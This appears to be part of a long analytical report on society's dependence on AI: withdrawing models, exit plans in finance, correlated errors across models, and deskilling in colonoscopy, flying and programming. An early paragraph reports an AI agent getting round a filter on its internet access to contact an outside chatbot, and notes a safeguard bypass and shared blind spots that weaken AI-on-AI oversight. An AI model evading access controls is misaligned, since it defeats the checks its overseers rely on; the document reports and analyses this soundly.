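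Greater dependence can raise *H* as well as *C*, because a model that runs more of the economy can do more damage. If both rise tenfold, the threshold stays the same. But some forms of dependence raise only *C*. When a hospital throws away its paper forms or stops training doctors to read scans, the model becomes no more dangerous, but the hospital would suffer more from losing it. Keeping a fallback therefore protects against outages and also lets people act on a warning before they are sure of it.

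If withdrawing a model causes little disruption, officials may order it on thin evidence. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned after the Fable order that AI companies might become less open with the government about their models. If they do, officials will learn about fewer dangers, which could do more harm than the 18 days without Fable.

Officials could also do something less drastic than a ban. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. A government could use the scores to decide whether to demand a new classifier, limit access to vetted users or withdraw the model. Finding the problem before release would be less disruptive still, because *C* is close to zero when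 a model has no users. An executive order in June set up voluntary government testing for up to 30 days before release. Testing can miss problems, however, as it did when the US government helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch and Amazon still found a way past them two days after it.

In September 2026, according to a Press Trust of India report that month, OpenAI stopped a training run after an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, got round a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The company said it would also pause other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, so the wording could cover customers whose models browse the web or edit code. But the report's headline called it a pause in training, which would be an odd description if many customers had lost service.

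If the pause covered only OpenAI's internal work, it delayed the company's research without affecting customers. In that case, it is evidence that a developer will accept a setback to its own work over a safety problem, but weaker evidence that it would switch off a model hospitals were using.

### Exit plans in finance

Financial regulators already make companies plan for the loss of a supplier. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires a bank that buys computing services for a critical or important function to have and test an exit plan, which identifies alternatives and sets out how to move the work to them. The bank's contract must also require the supplier to keep the service running for a transition period while the bank leaves.

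A transition period would not have helped Fable's customers, because a contract can't require a supplier to break an export order. They had less than five hours between the order and the shutdown, mostly on a Friday evening. An exit plan for AI would therefore have to work without the supplier's cooperation and with almost no notice. Moving to another model from the same company, as Fable's users did, would work only if the company could still operate. Supervisors would also need to check that the banks had not all chosen the same alternative.

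DORA lets European supervisors designate critical suppliers and oversee them directly. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, through which many banks use AI models, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

The UK has similar rules for "critical third parties", also in force since January 2025. Once the Treasury designates a supplier, the supplier must test its resilience, report serious incidents and prepare for its services ending for any reason. A year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and a parliamentary committee criticised the delay. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech given on the day Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable, Breeden (2026) said it was up to central banks to keep the next technology surprise from becoming a test of financial stability.

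Designating an AI developer would let British or European supervisors see whether it could end a service in an orderly way. They would have no say over an order from the US government, so banks would still need an alternative that the same order couldn't remove.

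## Do different AI models make the same mistakes? Experiments on correlated error

A bank that needs an alternative outside one government's reach might keep a second AI model from a company in another country. The second model would help if the first were withdrawn, but much less if the first started giving wrong answers that the second also gave.

Unlike an outage, a silent error gives staff no reason to switch to the fallback, so harm builds up until somebody notices the error. A second model can help them notice sooner, but only if it gives a different answer from the first. Decades before chatbots, software engineers were asking how often separately written programs make the same mistakes.

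### Programs written by strangers

In 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer, so a fault in one version does no harm as long as most of the others are right. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do.

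*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. The students' programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The same team later traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in geometry.

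This could happen without the students copying from each other, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained this in a theoretical paper the year before. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program independently gets half of those wrong and all the others right. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If you multiplied the two rates, you would expect two programs to fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. But both will fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.25% of all inputs, or 100 times as many.

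Ron and his co-authors repeated the experiment with coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code. They used 23 models, five agent products (including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex) and three programming languages, for a total of 69 attempts. Of these, 48 produced programs that passed the same 200 tests. Most of the others never produced a working program.

On the million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs made no mistakes. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Using a different company's agent often made no difference. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent products, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

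The main fault was again in geometry. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much bigger than the smallest one that contains them, so the program could wrongly report that they don't fit. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation is convincing for a smaller group of faults, where the specification doesn't define how to measure an angle. The circle fault looks more like an ordinary mistake, which a clearer specification might not prevent.

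They then tried a majority vote with every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that gain came from any two better programs outvoting a single very bad one, which failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been about 173.

The vote still helped, since 68% of the groups made no mistakes, compared with 56% of the single programs. But no group failed more than 419 times, and many seem to have failed exactly that often, which suggests that one shared fault caused nearly all of the remaining failures. When two programs in a group have the same fault, they outvote a third that is right. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each. If all 18 had the same fault, about 31% of the possible groups would contain at least two of them, which is close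 to the 32% of groups that did fail.

This study used only one specification, with one program for each combination of agent, model and language. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a second replication from the same year, which also found substantial shared failure.

### Agreement when both models are wrong

Most AI models answer questions, and there is much more data on these than on software that calculates missile launches. How often two models agree is a misleading measure of shared mistakes, because two good models agree mostly when both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

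On a Stanford University leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picking would have given 33%, because each question had three wrong answers. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%. Random picking would have given 13% there, because most questions had ten options. In the most extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the two models.

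Random picking is a low standard, though, because people who write tests include tempting wrong answers. Human candidates with nothing in common would probably also agree more often than chance. The finding that more accurate models agree more in their errors is harder to dismiss. On the Stanford data, the estimated agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies is 60%. It rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, while coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face data, the same gain in accuracy adds 5 points, a shared company adds 7 and a shared architecture adds 8.

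Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which they call CAPA. It compares the agreement that two models actually show with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right, and so agree, on about 81% of questions. If two models with that accuracy agree on 90%, their CAPA is 0.09 / 0.19, or about 0.47. Independent models score 0 and identical ones can score up to 1. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

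Goel and his co-authors sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the higher their CAPA. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

Mistakes in the tests could explain part of both results. If a question's official answer is wrong, accurate models will tend to agree on the right one, and the researchers will count this as a shared error. Better models also make fewer mistakes to share. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer to half of those, while two strong models are both wrong on 5% and give the same wrong answer to four-fifths of those. Identical mistakes fall from 10% of all questions to 4%. A hospital would be better off with the strong models, but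 comparing their answers would reveal a smaller share of the remaining mistakes.

To measure how similar errors affect checking, Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct ones. The markers gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% for a Llama model from Meta. But the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern, which occurs because a marker that makes the same mistake as another model will mark the wrong answer as correct.

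Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models it compared got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. Each of the 160 had nine wrong answers. If the models had picked among these at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, so on some questions all 37 models gave the same wrong answer, and comparing their answers would not have revealed the error.

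### Three models and a majority vote

Suppose a hospital asks three models the same yes-or-no question and takes the majority answer. Each model is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027, and the probability that all three are wrong is 0.001, so the majority answer is wrong 2.8% of the time.

Now suppose half of each model's errors are common to all three. On 5% of questions, all three models are wrong together. On the other 95%, each is wrong independently about 5.3% of the time, which brings its total back to 10%. At least two of the three are then wrong on about 0.8% of those questions, so the vote is wrong with probability

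0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 ≈ 0.058

| Share of each model's errors common to all three | Majority is wrong | All three are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Half | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

The last column matters more for silent error. A careful hospital would send every split vote to a doctor, so only unanimous mistakes would get through. These would occur on one question in 1,000 if errors were independent, and on one in 20 if half the errors were shared. Adding more models can't bring the second rate below 5%, for the same reason that extra systems hardly change the result of the common-cause formula.

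Kim and his co-authors found that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong models always give the same answer, so the 60% doesn't belong in the first column of this table. To fill in that column, a hospital would need to know how often its own models are wrong on the same patients.

### Would more providers help?

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) claims that adding providers does not address the main cause of shared mistakes. If the main cause were reliance on one company's products, customers could avoid many of these mistakes by buying from several.

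They gave seven models 64 trading decisions, with different prices, trends and analysts' opinions. A sensible trader buys when the price is below the asset's true value and sells when it is above. The researchers removed the part of each model's trades that this gap explained, and measured how far the remainders moved together. If the remainder has variance σ² and the average correlation between models is ρ, the average of *N* models has variance

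(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as *N* grows. A single model's variance was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so averaging any number of models could remove only about half of the variance. The correlation was higher between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

This is weak evidence about the effect of sharing a provider. The paper lists eight models, two each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and any seven of them contain only three same-company pairs. Three pairs could easily fail to show a real difference. Each model also appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent observations, and the link with capability is less certain than the reported significance suggests. The much larger Hugging Face comparison did find that sharing a company or an architecture mattered. Together, the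 studies suggest that buying from several companies removes some shared mistakes but leaves many.

Ross and colleagues also ran simulated markets in which AI traders gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When the AI traders had accurate information, they brought the price closer to the asset's true value. In another version, every AI trader received eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling traders to use a lower one. The price in a market of only AI traders was then five to seven times further from the true value than in a market of only random traders.

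In that experiment, the shared cause was the commentary rather than anything inside the models. A hospital might have a similar problem if all its models read the same wrong laboratory result. But each simulated market contained only one kind of AI model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixture of models would have done better. Part of the correlation came from the simulation itself, since traders who start with the same cash and shares run out of them at about the same time.

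### How a better algorithm can make everyone worse off

Companies have a good reason to adopt the same model if it is better than what each of them had before. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that this can leave all of them worse off, even when nothing breaks and no unusual event occurs.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own recruiter or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, each hiring the highest-ranked applicant still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general assumptions, there is always some algorithm, more accurate than the recruiters, that each firm will choose whatever the other does, even though the two firms would hire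 better people on average if both used recruiters.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. There are three applicants, and one is outstanding.

| Position of the outstanding applicant | On a recruiter's list | On the algorithm's list |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 64% |
| Second | 25% | 24% |
| Last | 15% | 12% |

If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the outstanding applicant unless the algorithm ranks that person last, so they succeed 88% of the time. If both use recruiters, the first firm hires the outstanding applicant 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's recruiter independently judges the two remaining applicants and picks the outstanding one about 72.5% of the time. That adds 0.4 × 0.725 = 29 percentage points, for a total of 89%.

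However, neither firm gains by being the only one to go back to its recruiter. When both use the algorithm, each has a 44% chance of getting the outstanding applicant. If only one firm switches back, its chance falls to about 43%, but if both do, each has a 44.5% chance. The loss from both using the algorithm is tiny in this example, but it occurs even when the algorithm does not fail.

Other critics worry about applicants whom every firm turns down. In a simulation by Kim and his co-authors, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If every firm had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% received none. Some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20% doesn't measure how often the models were wrong.

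In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply to several of these objections. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 result, so he is partly re-examining his own argument. They point out that a shared algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people are left without work whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Someone who comes second on a shared list misses the first job but gets the next one. They also think missing an interview matters little to someone who wouldn't have got the job anyway.

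Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms have an advantage when the shared one is no better than each of them, because several independent estimates contain more information than one. The advantage shrinks if the separate algorithms make correlated errors, as the experiments suggest they do. It can also disappear if someone combines the separate algorithms into one, for example by averaging their scores. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 applicants, the combined algorithm produced the best hires, separate algorithms did almost as well, and a single ordinary algorithm did worse. But they doubt that combining is always practical, since somebody would have to collect all the information that each firm now gathers for itself.

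The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling concerns learning. If the first few recruiters scroll past a good applicant, a shared platform may stop showing that person to everyone. With separate platforms, each has its own chance to correct that first impression. They prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely to identify the better of two options. Platforms can reduce the problem by occasionally trying uncertain options, as many already do.

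Hedden and Raghavan make a good case that monoculture in hiring is less harmful than its critics feared. But their argument about jobs relies on a fixed number of places, and medicine, which they leave to future work, usually has no such limit. If every hospital uses a model that misses one kind of tumour, no other patient benefits from the missed diagnosis. They mention the comparison with farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop, but they don't assess sudden shared failure as an objection, and it is the most important one for a society that depends on AI. Combining many algorithms into one wouldn't remove a mistake that they all make, and the combined system could stop working for everyone at once.

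### Where shared mistakes come from

Models trained on the same data can have the same gaps in what they have learned. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analyse what happens when a small group of people is missing from that data. Suppose one borrower in 1,000 belongs to a group that repays its loans but looks unusual on paper, and five banks train their models on the same 1,000 records. The chance that no member of the group appears in those records is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If that happens, all five models may reject the whole group.

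If each bank collects its own 1,000 records independently, the chance that all five sets leave out the group is 37% to the fifth power, or about 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, no training method can close such a gap without more data. Other errors come from random choices the computer makes during training. Training several models on the same data can help with these, because the models are unlikely to all go wrong in the same place. Large language models are in a worse position than the five banks because many developers train them on the same public text, so separate collections may lack the same things.

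Shared components are a second cause. Two companies can sell differently named products built on the same base model, and each product may inherit that model's errors. Companies with unrelated models may use the same software to find documents or scan code. Ghanem argues that safety standards therefore test for the wrong kind of independence. The test is whether the checker belongs to a separate organisation with its own staff and budget, but two such organisations can license the same model.

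Models can also share weaknesses to attack. An input designed to fool one model may fool related models too, and false material planted in public sources can reach every developer who trains on them. Ordinary shared errors appear when a difficult case happens to arise, but an attacker can choose the moment and could use the same weakness against many organisations on the same day.

Ghanem proposes a test of whether a checker is independent of the system it checks. The tester measures how often the checker misses planted faults from another source and how often it misses faults the system made itself, then divides the second rate by the first. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. If the checker misses 10% of the planted faults and 30% of the system's own, the ratio is 3, and the two share blind spots.

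For some faults, a conventional tool gives a better second opinion than another model. A program that checks whether a drug dose exceeds a fixed limit doesn't learn from the same text as the model, so it is unlikely to share the model's mistake, but it can catch only the faults it was built for. A doctor can catch a wider range of faults, but as Ghanem notes, a person who reads the machine's answer before forming a view is no longer independent of it. A hospital would do better to have the doctor record a diagnosis before seeing the machine's answer, at least for a sample of cases. This works only while the doctor can still diagnose unaided.

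### From test questions to patients

How often models agree on a test does not measure how often the hospitals or banks using them would make the same mistake on the same day. The leaderboard studies used multiple-choice questions, partly because researchers have no precise way to compare mistakes in free text. Two models that choose the same wrong option might give a doctor different explanations, one of which might make the doctor suspicious. A long written answer also offers many more ways to be wrong than three or nine options do, so identical errors may be rarer in practice.

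Real use can also create shared errors that don't appear in tests. Two hospitals may add the same faulty treatment guideline to their models' instructions, or give the models records from the same badly designed form. Changes in the world after training, such as a new disease, may also leave every model out of date at once. But two hospitals that use the same model with different instructions and patient records may get different answers.

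A test score also counts a mistake about medieval history the same as a mistake about a drug dose. Frequent shared errors are fairly harmless if they are concentrated in questions that nobody acts on, but even rare ones could kill people if they include a common emergency. The two large leaderboard studies cover only models from early 2025 or before, so they can't confirm whether the trend towards more similar errors has continued in the far more capable models released since then.

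These experiments also provide little evidence about repair. Ron and his co-authors found their programs' shared faults because they could compare them with a reference program. Hospitals have no such reference for most decisions, so a shared error could last for months without any disagreement between models to reveal it. Hospitals could learn more by pooling cases in which the correct answer is later established another way, such as by a biopsy or an operation, and counting how often their different models had all missed it.

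## Do people lose the skills they hand over? Colonoscopy, flying and programming

A doctor can catch an AI model's mistake, or take over when the model is down, only if they can still do the work alone. Some of the best evidence on whether people keep that ability comes from studies of colonoscopy, flying and programming. Most of the people in these studies learned their trade before AI could help with it, so the results are a better guide to the first years of reliance on AI than to a society that has relied on it for decades.

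### Fading, never learning, and having nobody to teach

A society can lose a skill because trained people stop practising it, because newcomers never learn it, or because the teachers retire and the training posts close. Medical researchers often use "deskilling" only for the first of these. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* limits the term "AI-induced deskilling" to abilities that clinicians had already acquired, so it does not apply to a junior doctor who never had the skill.

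Skills can begin to fade within months, and practice can often restore them. If newcomers never learn the skills, the loss spreads more slowly, as people join and leave the profession. Suppose a profession has 30,000 members who each work for 30 years, so 1,000 join and 1,000 retire every year. If newcomers stop learning to work without AI, 20,000 members will still be able to do so after ten years, and 5,000 after 25. Nobody would notice the loss from the work itself as long as the AI kept running.

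The number of people who can still teach the skill then determines how fast the profession can recover. If the AI disappears and each skilled person can train one other in two years, their number doubles every two years. A profession that once had 20,000 skilled people would get back to that number in four years if 5,000 were left, but would need about 17 years if only 50 were left. If nobody is left, people have to work the skill out again from records and experiments, as engineers have had to do with some lost manufacturing know-how.

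### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large intestine and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Removing them prevents cancer, so a standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using an AI system in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers reviewed records from about three months before the AI was introduced and three months after.

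| Period | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that over-reliance on AI might be part of the cause. The paper suggests that doctors who are used to AI may become less focused and feel less responsible when they work without it. It cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on.

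If AI did cause the whole drop, the doctors would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients out of every 1,000. That would be a serious loss of quality, but they would still find adenomas in nearly four-fifths as many patients as before. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, going from 0.062 per examination to 0.063, but these are rare enough that the study could easily have missed a real difference.

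### What else could explain the drop?

Comparing one season with the next can't show that AI was the cause, because other things changed too. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, suggests that busier doctors may have been tired or short of time. He also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, rather than change their habits.

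The workload explanation is weaker than those numbers suggest. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The study counted only diagnostic examinations, so some of the increase probably replaced uncounted screening work. But the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check whether anyone was rushing.

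The patients also changed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over but in only 15% of younger ones. If the share of older patients fell by 6 percentage points, for example, the detection rate would drop by about 1.2 points from that change alone. There were also more men, which should have raised the rate because men have more adenomas. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before AI was introduced. They couldn't adjust for everything, since they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination.

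Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. This is puzzling because a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points. Perhaps the doctors had become so much less watchful that the AI didn't fully make up for it. Or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues favour a version of the first explanation, and add that the randomised trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work AI had already made worse.

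Most of the drop came from the five female doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest. This could be regression to the mean, where people who have had an unusually good spell return to normal. That would explain why the best performers fell most, but not why the average fell, unless the whole group had an unusually good autumn in 2021.

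Replying to letters from van de Sande and others, three of the researchers described the study as a way to generate hypotheses and asked for careful trials to test whether the effect is real. They didn't discuss workload. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

### Norwegian doctors after the AI was taken away

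A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across. This measure doesn't require a laboratory to confirm what the growth was.

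| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. After it was taken away, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start, after adjusting for differences between patients. Six of the 13 doctors had got worse, and the other seven had improved or stayed about the same.

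Both studies can be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI has gone. The two papers share an author, Yuichi Mori, so they don't come from rival camps. The Norwegian design is more relevant to an outage that lasts weeks or months, while the Polish study would be a better guide to the first day.

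The Norwegian result is less reassuring than it first appears, though. AI made no measurable difference to the experienced doctors while they had it, and people who never relied on a tool are unlikely to do much worse without it. The margin of error is also compatible with a real decline among these doctors, from 28% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, too few to judge them individually.

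Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors kept using AI for some examinations, much as in Poland, and their unaided detection did not decline. But doctors may improve with experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. Together, the colonoscopy studies suggest that AI may make experienced doctors somewhat less watchful while it is available to them, but they don't show that these doctors lose the ability to find adenomas.

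### Flying by hand

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In 1997, an American Airlines captain, Warren Vanderburgh, complained about "children of the magenta line", according to *Children Of The MagentAI* (Rudis, 2025), a self-published essay on software and security. Vanderburgh meant pilots who had come to depend on the coloured course line on their navigation screens.

Stephen Casner and colleagues tested this worry in 2014 by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments reasonably well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that hand flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next on the route, or recognising that an instrument had failed. Their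 performance on these tasks was related to how much their minds wandered while the automation was flying.

In a study published in 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since a skill can be mostly intact and still be weaker than it would be with regular practice.

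If the same pattern holds for AI, people may keep the visible skills of a job longer than the judgement that goes with them. A programmer might still write correct code but struggle to work out which of twenty connected programs is causing a fault. Engineers would need that judgement most during a large outage.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft had three sets of probes for measuring its speed, and ice crystals blocked them at about the same time. This was a common-cause failure, because all the probes were exposed to the same ice. The autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable speed readings, and the pilots had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude.

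The aircraft was still flyable, and the readings became valid again within about a minute. But the pilot at the controls had raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded repeatedly. The crew needed to lower the nose to recover, but they never seem to have understood that the aircraft had stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

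Rudis presents the crash as an example of pilots who lacked recent experience of flying manually at high altitude. They did lack it, but it isn't clear that their skills had faded. The French investigators found that the two co-pilots, who were at the controls when the autopilot disconnected, had never been trained to fly manually at high altitude or to handle unreliable speed readings there. Ordinary flights gave them little chance to learn, because airliners normally cruise on autopilot. They may therefore never have had the skill, in which case their total flying hours would have been a poor guide to whether they could take over.

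The crash also shows a limit to any argument that people can relearn lost skills, because a crew in flight has only the skills it had at takeoff.

### Required practice, and whether it works

Aviation responds to this problem by making pilots practise. US rules require an airline pilot to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, in an aircraft or an approved simulator. Since 2019 US airlines have also had to train pilots in simulators to recover from a full stall and to fly with unreliable speed readings. The Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, has encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable.

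Haslbeck and Hoermann's results support the idea behind these rules, since the pilots with more recent practice flew more accurately. But they didn't assign pilots to long-haul or short-haul work at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Three landings every 90 days also give pilots little practice at the thinking tasks that Casner's pilots struggled with most. Practising those would mean turning off the map, or having an instrument fail without warning.

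It is hard to tell from accident records whether the practice prevents crashes. Rudis points out that flying became much safer as automation spread, and that the industry improved its training instead of giving up the automation. But engines, weather forecasts and air traffic control improved over the same decades. Fatal airline crashes are also now so rare that a rule could prevent one every few years without clearly changing the statistics. A further weakness of simulator sessions is that pilots expect something to go wrong in them.

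Most work that people now do with AI lacks even imperfect rules like these. A regulator can stop pilots from carrying passengers until they have practised, but programmers usually don't need a licence.

### Learning to program with AI

Newcomers are harder to study than experienced staff because they have no earlier performance to compare with. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, avoided this problem by running a randomised experiment. They gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. All of them knew Python, but none had used Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete answer on request, and half had no AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

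The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The gap was largest on debugging questions, where participants had to find the fault in a piece of code. The group without AI had met more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably taught them how to debug. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be chance, although four people in the group without AI ran out of time on the second task.

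Shen did this work on a fellowship at Anthropic, and Tamkin works there. The company sells AI programming tools, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
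| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. We can't conclude from this that AI does no harm when people ask it to explain things, because participants chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. The groups are also tiny. An experiment could test this by telling some people to ask for explanations and others to have the AI write everything.

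The quiz came almost immediately after the tasks, so the study doesn't show what anyone remembered a month later. The skill it measured was also small: the group without AI learned two-thirds of the quiz material in under half an hour, and someone from the AI group could presumably catch up in an afternoon. The experiment is worrying mainly because of what it suggests about how people learn at work. If the same thing happens with each new tool for ten years, programmers may fill the gaps as they go, or the gaps may accumulate and take much longer than an afternoon to fill, but nobody has followed people for long enough to know.

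The effect could be larger outside the laboratory, because the assistant used GPT-4o, an old model by the standards of late 2026, and participants had to type their questions into a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn less from agents that write code without such questions, since thinking about what to ask is a way of learning. In two early trial runs, 35% and 25% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, the second time despite explicit warnings. These were paid online workers who may have wanted to finish quickly, so this doesn't show that they couldn't manage without it. But a company should probably test its programmers' claims that they can work without AI.

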